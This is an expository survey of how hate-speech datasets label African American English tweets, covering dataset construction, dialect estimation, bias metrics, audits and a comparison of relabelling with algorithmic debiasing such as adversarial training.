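# Relabelling or replacing hate-speech datasets to reduce racial bias

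## Hate-speech labels, dialect and the measures of bias

Hate-speech classifiers sort posts into categories such as "hate speech", "offensive" or "neither". Platforms use them because people post far more than moderators can read. Developers train a classifier on posts that human annotators have labelled, so it learns the annotators' habits of judgement, including how they judge African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Sap et al. (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that AAE is correlated with toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Researchers usually compare AAE with Standard American English (SAE), which some papers call white-aligned English.

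### How a classifier learns from labels

*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) describes a typical method. The researchers remove links and user names from each tweet, reduce its words to their stems, and count single words and runs of two or three words. They give extra weight to features that are rare across the dataset. For each label, logistic regression then computes a score $b + \sum_j w_j x_j$, where $x_j$ is the weighted count of feature $j$ and $w_j$ is a number that training adjusts to make the predictions match the human labels as closely as possible. A fixed function turns the score into a probability. The researchers fit the model on 80% of the tweets and test it on the other 20%.

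Many later systems start from BERT, a neural network that has already learned general patterns of English from a large body of text. Bäumler, Blöcher and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification*, found it among the most popular choices for sorting hate speech into subtypes. Developers still train it on human labels, so wrong labels cause errors in these systems too.

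*Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016) gives the tweet "I be tripping bruh" as an example of AAE. The "be" marks a habit, so the sentence means roughly "I keep overreacting, man". An annotator who does not know the construction might mistake it for aggression and mark the tweet offensive. Training on that label would raise the weights on "be tripping" and "bruh", making the next harmless tweet with "bruh" in it more likely to be flagged. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that a model can learn a spurious link between AAE and abuse even from perfect annotations, for instance if most of the tweets with "bruh" in the sample also contain insults.

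Slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed for its own use make the annotator's job harder. Words such as "queer", and a variant of the n-word that some African Americans use in everyday talk, carry less offensive intent when a member of the group says them. An annotator needs to know something about the speaker to judge such a word, but the dataset often contains only the text. An in-group annotator, who belongs either to the group whose speech is being judged or to the group the text targets, may still recognise the usage.

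### Strict and broad labels

Hate speech has no settled definition. According to Bäumler and colleagues, researchers tend to agree that it attacks people because of a group they belong to, but disagree about whether only protected minorities count as targets. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the United Nations definition, which covers attacks and pejorative or discriminatory language aimed at people because of who they are, including their religion, ethnicity or gender.

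Offensive and abusive language need not target such a group. In *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) told annotators that offensive language is profanity or rudeness meant to insult a particular person or group. Their "abusive" category included strongly impolite language with profanity that debases someone or something, or that shows "intense emotion". Read literally, this definition includes tweets that use profanity to express joy.

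"Toxic" is usually the broadest term. Annotators for *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, a set of over 100,000 discussion comments, decided whether each comment was toxic or a healthy contribution. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) merges the narrower labels "abusive" and "hateful" into "toxic".

A strict label, usually "hate speech", has a narrow definition. A broad label, usually "toxic", also covers offensive, abusive or harassing language. Some annotators might give "This damn bus is late again" a broad label, but none should give it a strict one. Papers define these labels differently, so the same label can mean different things in two datasets.

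### Four Twitter datasets

Tonneau and colleagues found in a survey of eight languages that Twitter is by far the most common source of hate-speech data. Four English Twitter datasets recur throughout the work on AAE.

Waseem and Hovy published the oldest of these datasets in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (2016). They searched Twitter for 17 terms, including slurs, "immigrant" and the hashtag of an Australian cooking show whose female contestants drew sexist comments. They labelled 16,914 of the 136,052 tweets themselves as racist, sexist or neither, and a gender studies student reviewed the labels. Their guide has eleven criteria, drawn partly from critical race theory. The first counts a tweet as offensive if it uses a sexist or racial slur, with no exception for reclaimed words. Nine users wrote all 1,972 tweets labelled racist.

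Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, tried to separate hate speech from language that is only offensive. They started with Hatebase, a lexicon of terms that internet users had reported as hate speech, found 33,458 Twitter users whose tweets contained those terms, and drew about 25,000 matching tweets from those users' timelines. At least three crowdworkers judged each tweet, and the majority decided its label. The study defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group or is intended to derogate, humiliate or insult its members. Crowdworkers were told that a single word, however offensive, was not enough to decide whether a tweet was hate speech. Because every tweet contains a lexicon term, the dataset includes very few ordinary tweets.

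Founta and colleagues wanted a dataset closer to everyday Twitter. They collected 32 million tweets over eleven days in 2017, filtered out spam and retweets, and sampled most of their dataset at random. The remaining eighth was a "boosted" sample of tweets with strongly negative sentiment and at least one offensive word. In trial rounds they offered seven labels, but workers kept confusing "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive", so the researchers merged the three into "abusive" and dropped "cyberbullying". "Hateful" stayed separate, with a definition close to the one in the Davidson dataset plus a list of attributes such as race, religion and disability. Five crowdworkers judged each tweet. Conditions were poor for recognising an American dialect. Venezuela was the most common country of origin among the workers, at 48%, against 9.8% for the United States, and, as Zhou and colleagues note,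 workers saw the tweet's text without the author's profile or the conversation around it.

*A Large Labeled Corpus for Online Harassment Research* (Golbeck and colleagues, 2017) describes the fourth dataset, 35,000 tweets that a team of researchers labelled by hand using a codebook they had developed. They picked the tweets with ten keywords and phrases related to anti-Black racism, Islamophobia, homophobia, antisemitism and sexism, according to Davidson and colleagues (2019). Two annotators judged each tweet and a third broke ties, according to *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021). The codebook defines hate speech as hate or extreme bias towards a group, but the final label is "harassment", which also covers threats and directed harassment. Tweets judged only "potentially offensive" are not labelled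 as harassment.

The Founta dataset's size and label shares depend on the release. It had about 80,000 tweets in the 2018 paper and about 100,000 in the updated version, which its creators describe in *Public Dataset for "Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior"* (2020). Zhou and colleagues use 86,000 because they discard spam. *On Analyzing Annotation Consistency in Online Abusive Behavior Datasets* (Awal, Cao and colleagues, 2020) gives exact counts for the larger release, in which the share of abusive tweets is about twice that of the earlier one.

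| Dataset and source of the count | Tweets | Label shares |
|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, original paper | 16,914 | neither 68.3%, sexist 20.0%, racist 11.7% |
| Davidson, counted by Awal and colleagues | 24,783 | offensive 77.4%, neither 16.8%, hate 5.8% |
| Founta, first release, counted by Halevy and colleagues | 79,996 | normal 66%, spam 16.8%, abusive 12.6%, hateful 4.5% |
| Founta, larger release, counted by Awal and colleagues | 99,999 | normal 53.9%, abusive 27.2%, spam 14.0%, hateful 5.0% |
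| Golbeck, original paper | 35,000 | non-harassment about 85%, harassment about 15% |

Many of the 35,000 tweets in the Golbeck dataset were duplicates, as Davidson and colleagues note, and the version that Golbeck's team released without them has 20,360. Halevy and colleagues give the share of harassing tweets as 15.7% in their text, but their table lists 4,760 out of 19,715, which is 24%. Waseem and Hovy released tweet identifiers and labels without the texts, so later users had to fetch the tweets again. Deletions probably explain why Awal and colleagues found only 82 tweets labelled "racism", even after adding a follow-up dataset.

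Hate speech is scarce in both the Davidson and the Founta data. This class imbalance, a large difference in the number of examples per label, leaves a classifier few examples from which to learn the rare label. An obvious remedy is a merged dataset, which combines several datasets after mapping their labels to a shared set. Annotation consistency, the degree to which similar texts carry the same label within or across datasets, limits how well this works.

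### Estimating whether a tweet is AAE

None of the four datasets records the author's race, so researchers estimate dialect from the text. Nearly all use the model of Blodgett and colleagues, who began with 59.2 million tweets from 2013 tagged with a US location. They matched each location to a census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people, and calculated the average African American, white, Hispanic and Asian shares of the population in each user's neighbourhoods.

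The model learns which words go with which category. It assigns every word in every tweet to one of the four and keeps revising the assignments. The probability that word $w$, in message $m$ by user $u$, belongs to category $k$ is

$$P(k) \propto \frac{N_{wk} + \beta/V}{N_k + \beta} \cdot \frac{N_{mk} + \alpha \pi_{uk}}{N_m + \alpha}$$

The first fraction is large if $w$ makes up a large share of the words currently assigned to category $k$. Here $N_{wk}$ counts the uses of $w$ in $k$, $N_k$ counts all words in $k$, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\beta$ smooths the estimate for rare words. The second fraction is large if much of the message is already assigned to $k$, or if the user's neighbourhood share $\pi_{uk}$ is high; $\alpha$ sets how much weight the neighbourhood share gets. A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood can therefore still be classed as SAE if its words are more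 typical of SAE. For a new tweet without a location, the trained model uses only the words and returns a proportion for each category. Researchers read the African American proportion as the probability that the tweet is AAE.

Blodgett and colleagues checked the model against known linguistic features of AAE. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciations, 30 were more strongly associated with the African American category. The habitual "be", as in "I be tripping bruh", appeared about twelve times as often in AAE-aligned tweets as in white-aligned ones.

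The estimate is an imperfect proxy for race because not all African Americans speak AAE and some AAE speakers are not African American. It also poses a problem for research on offensiveness, because the same word can produce both a high AAE score and an "offensive" label. Blodgett and colleagues found disguised swear words such as "axx" among the spellings most typical of the African American category.

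Researchers also choose the cut-off. Davidson and colleagues kept users whose tweets averaged at least 0.8 on the African American category. Halevy and colleagues lowered the cut-off to 0.6 for single tweets because the labelled datasets contain so little AAE. Even then, they found 4,878 AAE tweets in the Davidson data, 1,265 in the Founta data and only 92 in the Golbeck data.

### Measuring errors and disparities

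Suppose a classifier has judged 200 tweets, half of them AAE. The numbers are invented.

| | Labelled toxic, flagged | Labelled toxic, missed | Labelled harmless, flagged | Labelled harmless, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 36 | 4 | 18 | 42 |
| SAE | 16 | 4 | 8 | 72 |

The false positive rate is the share of texts labelled harmless that the classifier flags. It is higher for AAE, at 18 out of 60 (30%), than for SAE, at 8 out of 80 (10%). The false negative rate is the share of texts labelled harmful that the classifier misses. It is lower for AAE, at 4 out of 40 (10%), than for SAE, at 4 out of 20 (20%).

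F1 measures how well a classifier identifies the harmful class. Of the 78 tweets the classifier flags among all 200, 52 are toxic, so its precision is 0.67. It finds 52 of the 60 toxic tweets, so its recall is 0.87. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$, which here is 0.75.

Disparate impact is the rate at which AAE texts receive a given prediction divided by the rate for SAE texts. The classifier labels 54% of the AAE tweets and 24% of the SAE tweets "toxic", a ratio of 2.25. For "harmless", the rates are 46% and 76%, a ratio of 0.61. Halevy and colleagues report both versions of the measure and cite 0.8 to 1.2 as the acceptable range.

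All of these measures except disparate impact assume the labels are correct. If annotators had wrongly marked ten of the 36 AAE tweets in the first column as toxic, correcting those labels would raise the false positive rate for AAE to 28 out of 70, or 40%, and lower F1 to 0.66, even though the classifier's predictions had not changed. Disparate impact would stay at 2.25 because it ignores labels, but for the same reason it cannot separate bias from a real difference in content. A classifier that reproduced every original label would still have a disparate impact of 2, since annotators marked 40% of the AAE tweets and 20% of the SAE tweets as toxic.

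Small numbers also make bias harder to measure. Halevy and colleagues found that only 2.5% of the 502 AAE tweets in the Davidson test set were labelled harmless. That is about a dozen tweets, so misclassifying one changes the false positive rate by about eight percentage points.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, corrected for the agreement expected by chance: $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the expected agreement. If two people each mark a random 10% of tweets as hateful, they will agree on 82% of all tweets, so an observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5. Waseem and Hovy report a kappa of 0.84. Davidson and colleagues report 92% agreement for their 2017 dataset, but that figure is a score from the crowdsourcing platform and is not comparable with kappa.

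### Changing the data or changing the model

Relabelling means keeping a dataset's texts and labelling them again. People can do this by hand, but Zhou and colleagues tried automating it. They had a language model translate AAE tweets into SAE and changed a "toxic" label if a classifier judged the translation harmless. Replacement means building a new dataset, with new texts, new labels or both.

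Algorithmic mitigation leaves the labels as they are and changes the model, its training or the selection of training examples. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* trains a classifier to predict abuse while making its internal representation of a tweet less informative about dialect. Halevy and colleagues pass flagged AAE tweets to a second classifier that specialises in AAE. Zhou and colleagues also tested dropping training examples that look too easy, which counts as algorithmic mitigation because the remaining examples keep their original labels.

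Does relabelling or replacing the data reduce racial disparities more than algorithmic mitigation does? Can annotators produce fairer labels in the first place? Can researchers combine datasets that use different definitions, and choose between broad and strict labels, without losing accuracy or fairness?

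## Audits of how existing datasets label African American English

Researchers have audited these datasets in two ways. Some compare the labels that annotators gave to tweets in African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE). Others train a classifier on the dataset and count how often it flags new tweets in each variety. With both methods, AAE tweets receive broad labels more often than SAE tweets in nearly every dataset. Results for strict labels vary more across datasets.

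### Labels on AAE tweets

Sap et al. computed the correlation between a tweet's estimated probability of being AAE and each label. In the Davidson data, it is 0.42 for "offensive", −0.41 for "neither" and −0.06 for "hate speech". In the Founta data, it is 0.36 for "abusive", 0.14 for "hateful" and −0.31 for "normal". Tweets more likely to be AAE are therefore more often labelled offensive or abusive, but they are more often labelled hateful only in the Founta data.

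A single common word could produce such correlations, so Sap et al. recomputed them for each word after removing the tweets that contain it. Almost all of the correlations persisted. The exception was "hateful" in the Founta data, where the correlation with AAE falls from 0.14 to 0.05 without tweets that contain the n-word variant ending in "-a" or its plural. Much of the link between AAE and the "hateful" label in that dataset thus comes from this one reclaimed word. Removing the same tweets slightly raises the correlation with "abusive", to 0.38.

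Halevy and colleagues give the percentage of AAE and SAE tweets under each label, using a cut-off of 0.6. Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze (2022), in *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes*, did the same with a cut-off of 0.5 and added HateXplain, a dataset of posts from Twitter and Gab, a platform known for hosting far-right groups. In the table, "toxic" includes hate speech.

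| Dataset | Study | AAE tweets | Toxic: AAE | Toxic: SAE | Hate: AAE | Hate: SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Halevy | 4,878 | 98% | 80% | 4% | 6% |
| Davidson | Maronikolakis | 8,099 | 97.2% | 48.2% | 4.0% | 7.5% |
| Founta | Halevy | 1,265 | 84% | 26% | 21% | 4% |
| Founta | Maronikolakis | 4,177 | 86.8% | 19.5% | 17.6% | 4.9% |
| Golbeck | Halevy | 92 | 50% | 24% | – | – |
| HateXplain | Maronikolakis | 1,103 | 54.4% | 61.7% | 15.3% | 35.0% |

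Under a strict label, the gap slightly reverses in the Davidson data but persists in the Founta data. In the Founta data, it shrinks from 58 percentage points to 17 but grows in relative terms. Annotators called AAE tweets toxic about three times as often as SAE tweets, and hateful about five times as often. The instructions may explain some of the difference between the two datasets. Davidson's crowdworkers were told not to treat any single word as proof of hate speech, while a single word accounts for much of the link between AAE and the "hateful" label in Founta's data.

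*Intersectional Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Datasets* (Kim, Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) also examined the Founta data and reported that African American tweets were up to 3.7 times as likely as others to be labelled "abusive".

HateXplain is an exception, since its SAE posts carry both labels more often than its AAE posts. A likely reason is that some of its posts come from Gab, a far-right platform, and these should include a lot of real hate speech in SAE. The gap between dialects in a dataset therefore depends on where its texts come from as well as on how annotators read them.

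### Flagging rates of trained classifiers

Sap et al. then trained one neural network on the Davidson data and another on the Founta data. On held-out tweets not labelled "offensive", the Davidson classifier predicted that label for 46% of the AAE tweets and 9% of the white-aligned ones. On those not labelled "abusive", the Founta classifier predicted that label for 26% of the AAE tweets and 4.5% of the white-aligned ones. These rates appear to count a tweet labelled "hate speech" but predicted "offensive" as a false positive, so they probably do not describe harmless tweets alone. By Maronikolakis's figures, the AAE tweets in the Davidson data include more hate speech (4.0%) than harmless text (2.8%). For the "hate speech" label, the Davidson classifier had a lower false positive rate on AAE tweets (0.8%) than on white-aligned ones (3.8%).

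Held-out tweets come from the same skewed sample as the training data, so Sap et al. also ran both classifiers on two outside collections. In the large Blodgett corpus, where dialect is estimated from the text, the Davidson classifier gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. The Founta classifier's averages for "abusive" were 24.6% and 11.4%. The second collection holds 5.4 million tweets by survey participants who reported their own race, including 374 African American and 3,184 white users. The averages for these two groups were 20.0% and 13.5% for "offensive", and 10.8% and 7.4% for "abusive". The disparity is about 2.1 to 1 by estimated dialect and 1.5 to 1 by self-reported race.

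The 2019 audit by Davidson and colleagues covers the four datasets already described and a fifth that Waseem published in 2016. For the fifth, feminist and anti-racism activists relabelled 2,876 of the Waseem and Hovy tweets and labelled a new sample, for a total of 6,909. The researchers trained one word-count classifier per dataset. They selected 1.1 million tweets by users whose language was mostly AAE and 14.5 million by users whose language was mostly SAE. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group and averaged the share of tweets that each classifier assigned to each label.

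The table gives the main results. The last two columns come from a second experiment, which compared only tweets containing the "-a" variant of the n-word, or only tweets containing "b*tch".

| Training data | Label | AAE flagged | SAE flagged | Ratio | Ratio, n-word variant | Ratio, "b*tch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Waseem and Hovy | sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 | 1.48 | 1.02 |
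| Waseem | racism | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Waseem | sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 | 1.55 | 1.20 |
| Davidson | hate | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Davidson | offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Golbeck | harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Founta | hate | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 | 0.98 | 2.73 |
| Founta | abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 | 1.30 | 0.96 |

Nearly all of the differences in the first experiment are statistically significant, but with a million draws per group even a trivial difference would be, so the ratios are more informative. The two "racism" labels are the exceptions to the general pattern. Most of the racist tweets in those datasets are anti-Muslim, and the resulting classifiers labelled hardly any tweets from either group as racist.

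In the Davidson "hate" row, the classifier assigns the label to AAE tweets 2.6 times as often as to SAE tweets, although annotators gave it to AAE tweets slightly less often. The two comparisons use different tweets. Most tweets in the outside corpus, unlike those in the Davidson dataset, contain no Hatebase term, and those that do are more often AAE. The n-word variant occurs in 2.25% of the AAE tweets and 0.15% of the SAE tweets. Among tweets containing it, the classifier predicts hate speech slightly less often for AAE tweets than for SAE tweets.

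Word frequency does not explain the whole disparity. Based on the audit's figures, subtracting tweets with the n-word variant from both groups lowers the ratio for Davidson's "hate" label from 2.6 to about 2.0, and for Founta's from 1.8 to about 1.6. Other flagged words must explain some of the remainder. Davidson and colleagues expect that innocuous features of AAE also contribute, but they did not examine which features their classifiers relied on.

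The classifiers were also poor at recognising hate speech. Only about a third of the "hate" predictions that the Davidson and Founta classifiers made on their own datasets matched the human label, so the ratios for "hate" compare two groups of mostly wrong predictions.

### Three possible causes

The gap could come from how researchers collected the tweets, from how annotators read them, or from real differences in what people wrote.

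Keyword sampling affects the Davidson data most. At Halevy's cut-off, AAE makes up about 20% of that dataset and 1.4% of Founta's, which is mostly a random sample. According to Davidson and colleagues, the lexicon terms associated with AAE are more common on Twitter than the other terms, so the search returned too many AAE tweets. The AAE tweets it returned were also not typical of AAE. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* reports that 20 words from Hatebase appeared in about 2% of tweets in a general AAE corpus and about 20% of tweets in the hate-speech datasets.

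The search also determined which harmless tweets entered the dataset. Sap et al. found that "bird", "yankees" and "charlie", which are in Hatebase but usually harmless, count as evidence against hate speech in a classifier trained on the Davidson data. Tweets about baseball and birds probably gave SAE a supply of harmless examples that AAE lacked. Part of the gap between 98% and 80% would then exist even if every annotator had applied the definitions perfectly.

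The second cause is that annotators misread AAE. The best evidence is an experiment by Sap et al., in which workers rated AAE tweets as less offensive once they knew the dialect. The content of the tweets also supports this explanation. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, sorted 75,023 tweets from the Founta data into 30 topics by which words occur together. Two topics were especially common in tweets labelled abusive or hateful. One consists of casual cursing, and its share of a tweet rises steeply with the probability that the tweet is AAE. The researchers doubted that its typical tweets, which include a complaint about having to visit Mississippi, were meant to be abusive. The other mixes angry outbursts, personal attacks and pornography, and becomes less common as the probability of AAE rises. The same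 label thus seems to cover fairly mild AAE tweets and much harsher SAE ones, although this rests on two researchers' reading of the ten most typical tweets per topic.

A classifier trained on Waseem's dataset, which activists labelled, flags AAE tweets as sexist twice as often as SAE tweets. The activists may have misread AAE despite their expertise, but the cause may instead be the sampling, since Waseem took the tweets from the same keyword search as the earlier dataset.

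Real differences in content are the hardest cause to assess because whether a label is correct depends on how "offensive" is defined. If it covers any profanity, and AAE tweets contain more profanity, then a higher rate of "offensive" labels is correct. In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on the Davidson and Founta data, applied them to AAE tweets, and replaced the swear words in about 6,000 of those tweets with milder words of similar meaning. The share classified as hateful, abusive or offensive fell by roughly 20 to 30%. Four kinds of AAE grammar, such as its auxiliary verbs, made little difference. The experiment shows that word choice causes many of the flags, but not whether flagging a swear word is a mistake.

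*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) compares six tools for scoring toxicity or sentiment on YouTube comments, tweets and two sets of spoken interviews, with statistical controls for grammar, types of words and meaning. AAE expressions still affected the scores of most tools. Content is therefore less likely to explain the whole disparity, as far as the controls capture it.

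Relabelling corrects only the labels that annotators got wrong by misreading a tweet. Suppose annotators who know AAE changed a third of the "toxic" labels on AAE tweets in the Davidson data to "harmless". The toxic share for AAE would drop from 98% to about 65%, below the 80% for SAE. A classifier trained on the new labels would have many harmless AAE tweets to learn from, which should help. But all of those tweets would contain a Hatebase term, and the dataset would still include almost no everyday AAE, which only new texts can supply. Careful annotators would also keep the "toxic" label on tweets that meet the definition, so the gap those tweets produce would remain. Someone could narrow the definition to exclude friendly swearing, but that would be a decision about what to moderate rather than a correction of errors.

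### The assumption of equal rates

Most comparisons on outside tweets depend on an assumption about how much toxic language each group writes. These tweets have no toxicity labels, so a difference in flagging rates shows bias only if the true rates of toxicity are equal, or at least closer than the flagging rates. Sap et al. say in a footnote that they assume the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and that checking this would require a deep understanding of norms around profanity. Zhou and colleagues make the same assumption about writers of different races. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* goes further and treats all 20,000 tweets in its AAE sample as harmless, on the grounds that hate speech is rare.

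The size of the bias depends heavily on the true rates of abuse in each group. The Founta classifier in the 2019 audit labels 17.8% of AAE tweets and 8.0% of SAE tweets abusive. If 8% of tweets in both groups were really abusive, at least 9.8% of all AAE tweets would be false alarms. If the true rates were 15% and 7%, the classifier could be overestimating abuse by only about three percentage points in AAE and one in SAE. The flagging rates alone are not enough to distinguish these cases.

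Researchers make the assumption because comparing false positive rates instead would rely on the labels that are in doubt. It is a reasonable default for broad labels, and perhaps too cautious for strict ones. Davidson and colleagues expected more racist language in the SAE tweets because white users often target African Americans with racism. If they are right, equal flagging rates for racist hate speech would already be a sign of bias against AAE.

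One way around the problem is to test classifiers on sentences written to have a known correct label. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites results from HateCheck, a test suite of this kind. Four models correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of its harmless uses of reclaimed slurs as non-hateful, but handled harmless profanity almost perfectly. So at least some of the flags on reclaimed words are errors, whatever the true rates are. However, HateCheck does not cover AAE as a whole, and it cannot show how much of the disparity on real tweets comes from such errors.

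### Sensitivity to the dialect estimate

The audits also depend on which tweets count as AAE. Halevy and colleagues use a probability cut-off of 0.6 and find 1,265 AAE tweets in the Founta data, about 1,060 of them toxic. Maronikolakis and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.5 and find 4,177, about 3,630 of them toxic. Zhou and colleagues assign each tweet to its most probable dialect and find 8,260 toxic AAE tweets. Their rule is looser than a cut-off of 0.5 because the model has four categories, so a tweet that scores 35% African American, 30% white, 20% Hispanic and 15% other would count as AAE. They also used a version of the dataset with about 32,000 toxic tweets, against 24,821 in Halevy's, but this explains only a small part of the eightfold difference between their count of toxic AAE tweets and Halevy's.

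Stricter cut-offs for classifying a tweet as AAE leave very few tweets to analyse. When Halevy and colleagues raised theirs from 0.6 to 0.8, the number of AAE tweets fell from 502 to 74 in the Davidson test set and from 117 to 7 in the Founta test set.

Studies that state the same cut-off do not always seem to have used it. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* states a cut-off of 0.8 and reports that annotators marked 97% of the AAE tweets in its Davidson test set as toxic, leaving 49 harmless ones. These figures imply that more than 1,600 of the roughly 3,700 tweets in the test set, or over 40%, were AAE. Halevy and colleagues found that 3% of tweets were AAE at 0.8, and Maronikolakis and colleagues found only 33% even at 0.5. *Demoting Racial Bias* therefore probably used a looser rule than the one it describes.

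The comparison group also matters. Halevy's "SAE" appears to mean every tweet below the AAE cut-off, since the two groups add up to the whole dataset. It therefore includes thousands of tweets that the model scores as partly AAE, most of them toxic. This may be why 80% of SAE tweets in the Davidson data are toxic in Halevy's count and 48% in Maronikolakis's, although the two studies' figures for AAE are nearly the same.

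Changing the cut-off affects the size of the results much more than their direction. At both 0.5 and 0.6, AAE tweets in the Davidson data are labelled toxic more often than SAE tweets but hateful less often. In the Founta data, both labels are more common for AAE tweets. The correlations from Sap et al. use the dialect probability itself, so they need no cut-off.

Davidson and Bhattacharya acknowledge that circularity may inflate the link between AAE and abuse, because the dialect model and the annotators may respond to the same words. A better cut-off would not remove this problem, and a cut-off for single tweets makes it worse, because it favours tweets full of strongly marked words over the everyday tweets of AAE speakers. The figures for self-reported race do not depend on the dialect model, and the disparity there is smaller, at 1.5 rather than 2.1. The drop could be due to circularity,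 or to many African Americans tweeting in SAE much of the time.

The rule used to identify AAE tweets also determines how many labels a relabelling project would need to check. Reviewing every toxic AAE tweet in the Founta data would mean checking about 1,060 labels under Halevy's rule and 8,260 under Zhou's.

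## Training experiments that compare new algorithms with corrected labels

Reviewing thousands of labels by hand takes time and money, so many researchers change the classifier instead. On the Davidson and Founta data, most of their methods reduced false alarms on AAE only slightly. Zhou and colleagues compared several such methods with a classifier trained on partly corrected labels, and that classifier did modestly better. However, the corrections came from a language model and a biased classifier, not from people who know AAE.

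### Biased labels in training and in testing

If annotators marked harmless AAE tweets as toxic, a classifier that flags such tweets fits its training data well. Algorithmic mitigation adds another goal, such as ignoring dialect, but the wrong labels stay in the training data and work against that goal. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers deliberately corrupted good data and found that flipping some of a disadvantaged group's labels harmed fairness considerably more than reducing the group's share of the data.

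Researchers also tend to take their test tweets from the same dataset, so the test labels have the same kinds of mistakes. A classifier therefore scores higher on accuracy when it repeats the annotators' mistakes than when it avoids them. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) calls it a contradiction to admit that labels are biased and then measure accuracy against them. The supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy is then partly a trade-off between fairness and reproducing past unfairness. *How to be fair?* (2024) calls the trade-off false for the same reason. According to *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), papers often mention that their labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias.

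The false positive rate counts only tweets that annotators labelled harmless, so it leaves out every harmless tweet that they marked as toxic. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* therefore treats the measured rate for AAE as a lower bound. In the Founta test set used by Halevy and colleagues, annotators labelled 17 of the 117 AAE tweets harmless and 100 toxic. A standard BERT classifier flagged about 4 of the 17, a false positive rate of 23%, and nearly all of the 100. If ten of those 100 tweets were really harmless, the true false positive rate would be about half (14 of 27).

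Work on other kinds of data, where researchers had both clean and biased labels, confirms that such errors can be large. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports a case in which researchers corrupted the labels of a set of face photographs. When they raised the corruption from 50% to 75%, the performance gap between groups grew from 5.5% to 17.0% measured against the clean labels, but seemed to shrink from 11.4% to 10.0% measured against the corrupted ones.

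*ABCFair* (2024) compares fairness methods on school-performance data that has two sets of labels, one biased and one not. All the models learned from the biased labels. Fairer models were less accurate on the biased test labels, which is the usual trade-off, but more accurate on the unbiased ones. The methods that seemed to have the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased labels.

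The models in *ABCFair* never saw a corrected label in training, yet mitigation brought some of their predictions closer to the truth. Biased test labels are therefore not proof that algorithms cannot work. Such labels can hide a method's successes as well as its failures. They also make relabelling look worse than it is, since a classifier trained on corrected labels will disagree with an uncorrected test set.

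### Making dialect harder to detect

Xia, Field and Tsvetkov tried adversarial training in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. Their system has three parts. An encoder turns a tweet into a list of numbers, a classifier uses those numbers to predict whether the tweet is abusive, and a second classifier, the adversary, uses the same numbers to predict whether the tweet is AAE. The researchers first train the encoder and the classifier in the ordinary way. They then alternate between two steps for ten rounds. In one step, the adversary learns to recognise AAE from the encoder's output. In the other, the encoder $H$ and the classifier $C$ change so as to minimise

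$$\alpha \cdot L(C(H(x)), y) + (1-\alpha) \cdot L(D(H(x)), 0.5)$$

Here $L$ measures the size of an error, $x$ is the tweet and $y$ is its toxicity label. The first term is small when the classifier predicts the label correctly. The second term is small when the adversary $D$ outputs 0.5, meaning it cannot predict whether the tweet is AAE. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.05, which puts most of the weight on hiding the dialect.

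This worked to some extent on the Founta data. The share of AAE test tweets wrongly classified as abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and the share wrongly classified as hateful fell from 3.2% to 2.6%. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point. In an outside sample of AAE tweets, the share classified as abusive fell from 16.4% to 14.3%. That sample has no human toxicity labels, so annotators' mistakes cannot have produced the improvement, but the researchers had to assume that all of its tweets were harmless.

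On the Davidson data, the method raised the false positive rate for "offensive" from 38.3% to 42.6%, and the rate in the outside sample rose slightly too. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the small number of harmless AAE tweets in the test set, which leaves little room to improve. There were only 49, so the increase amounts to about two tweets.

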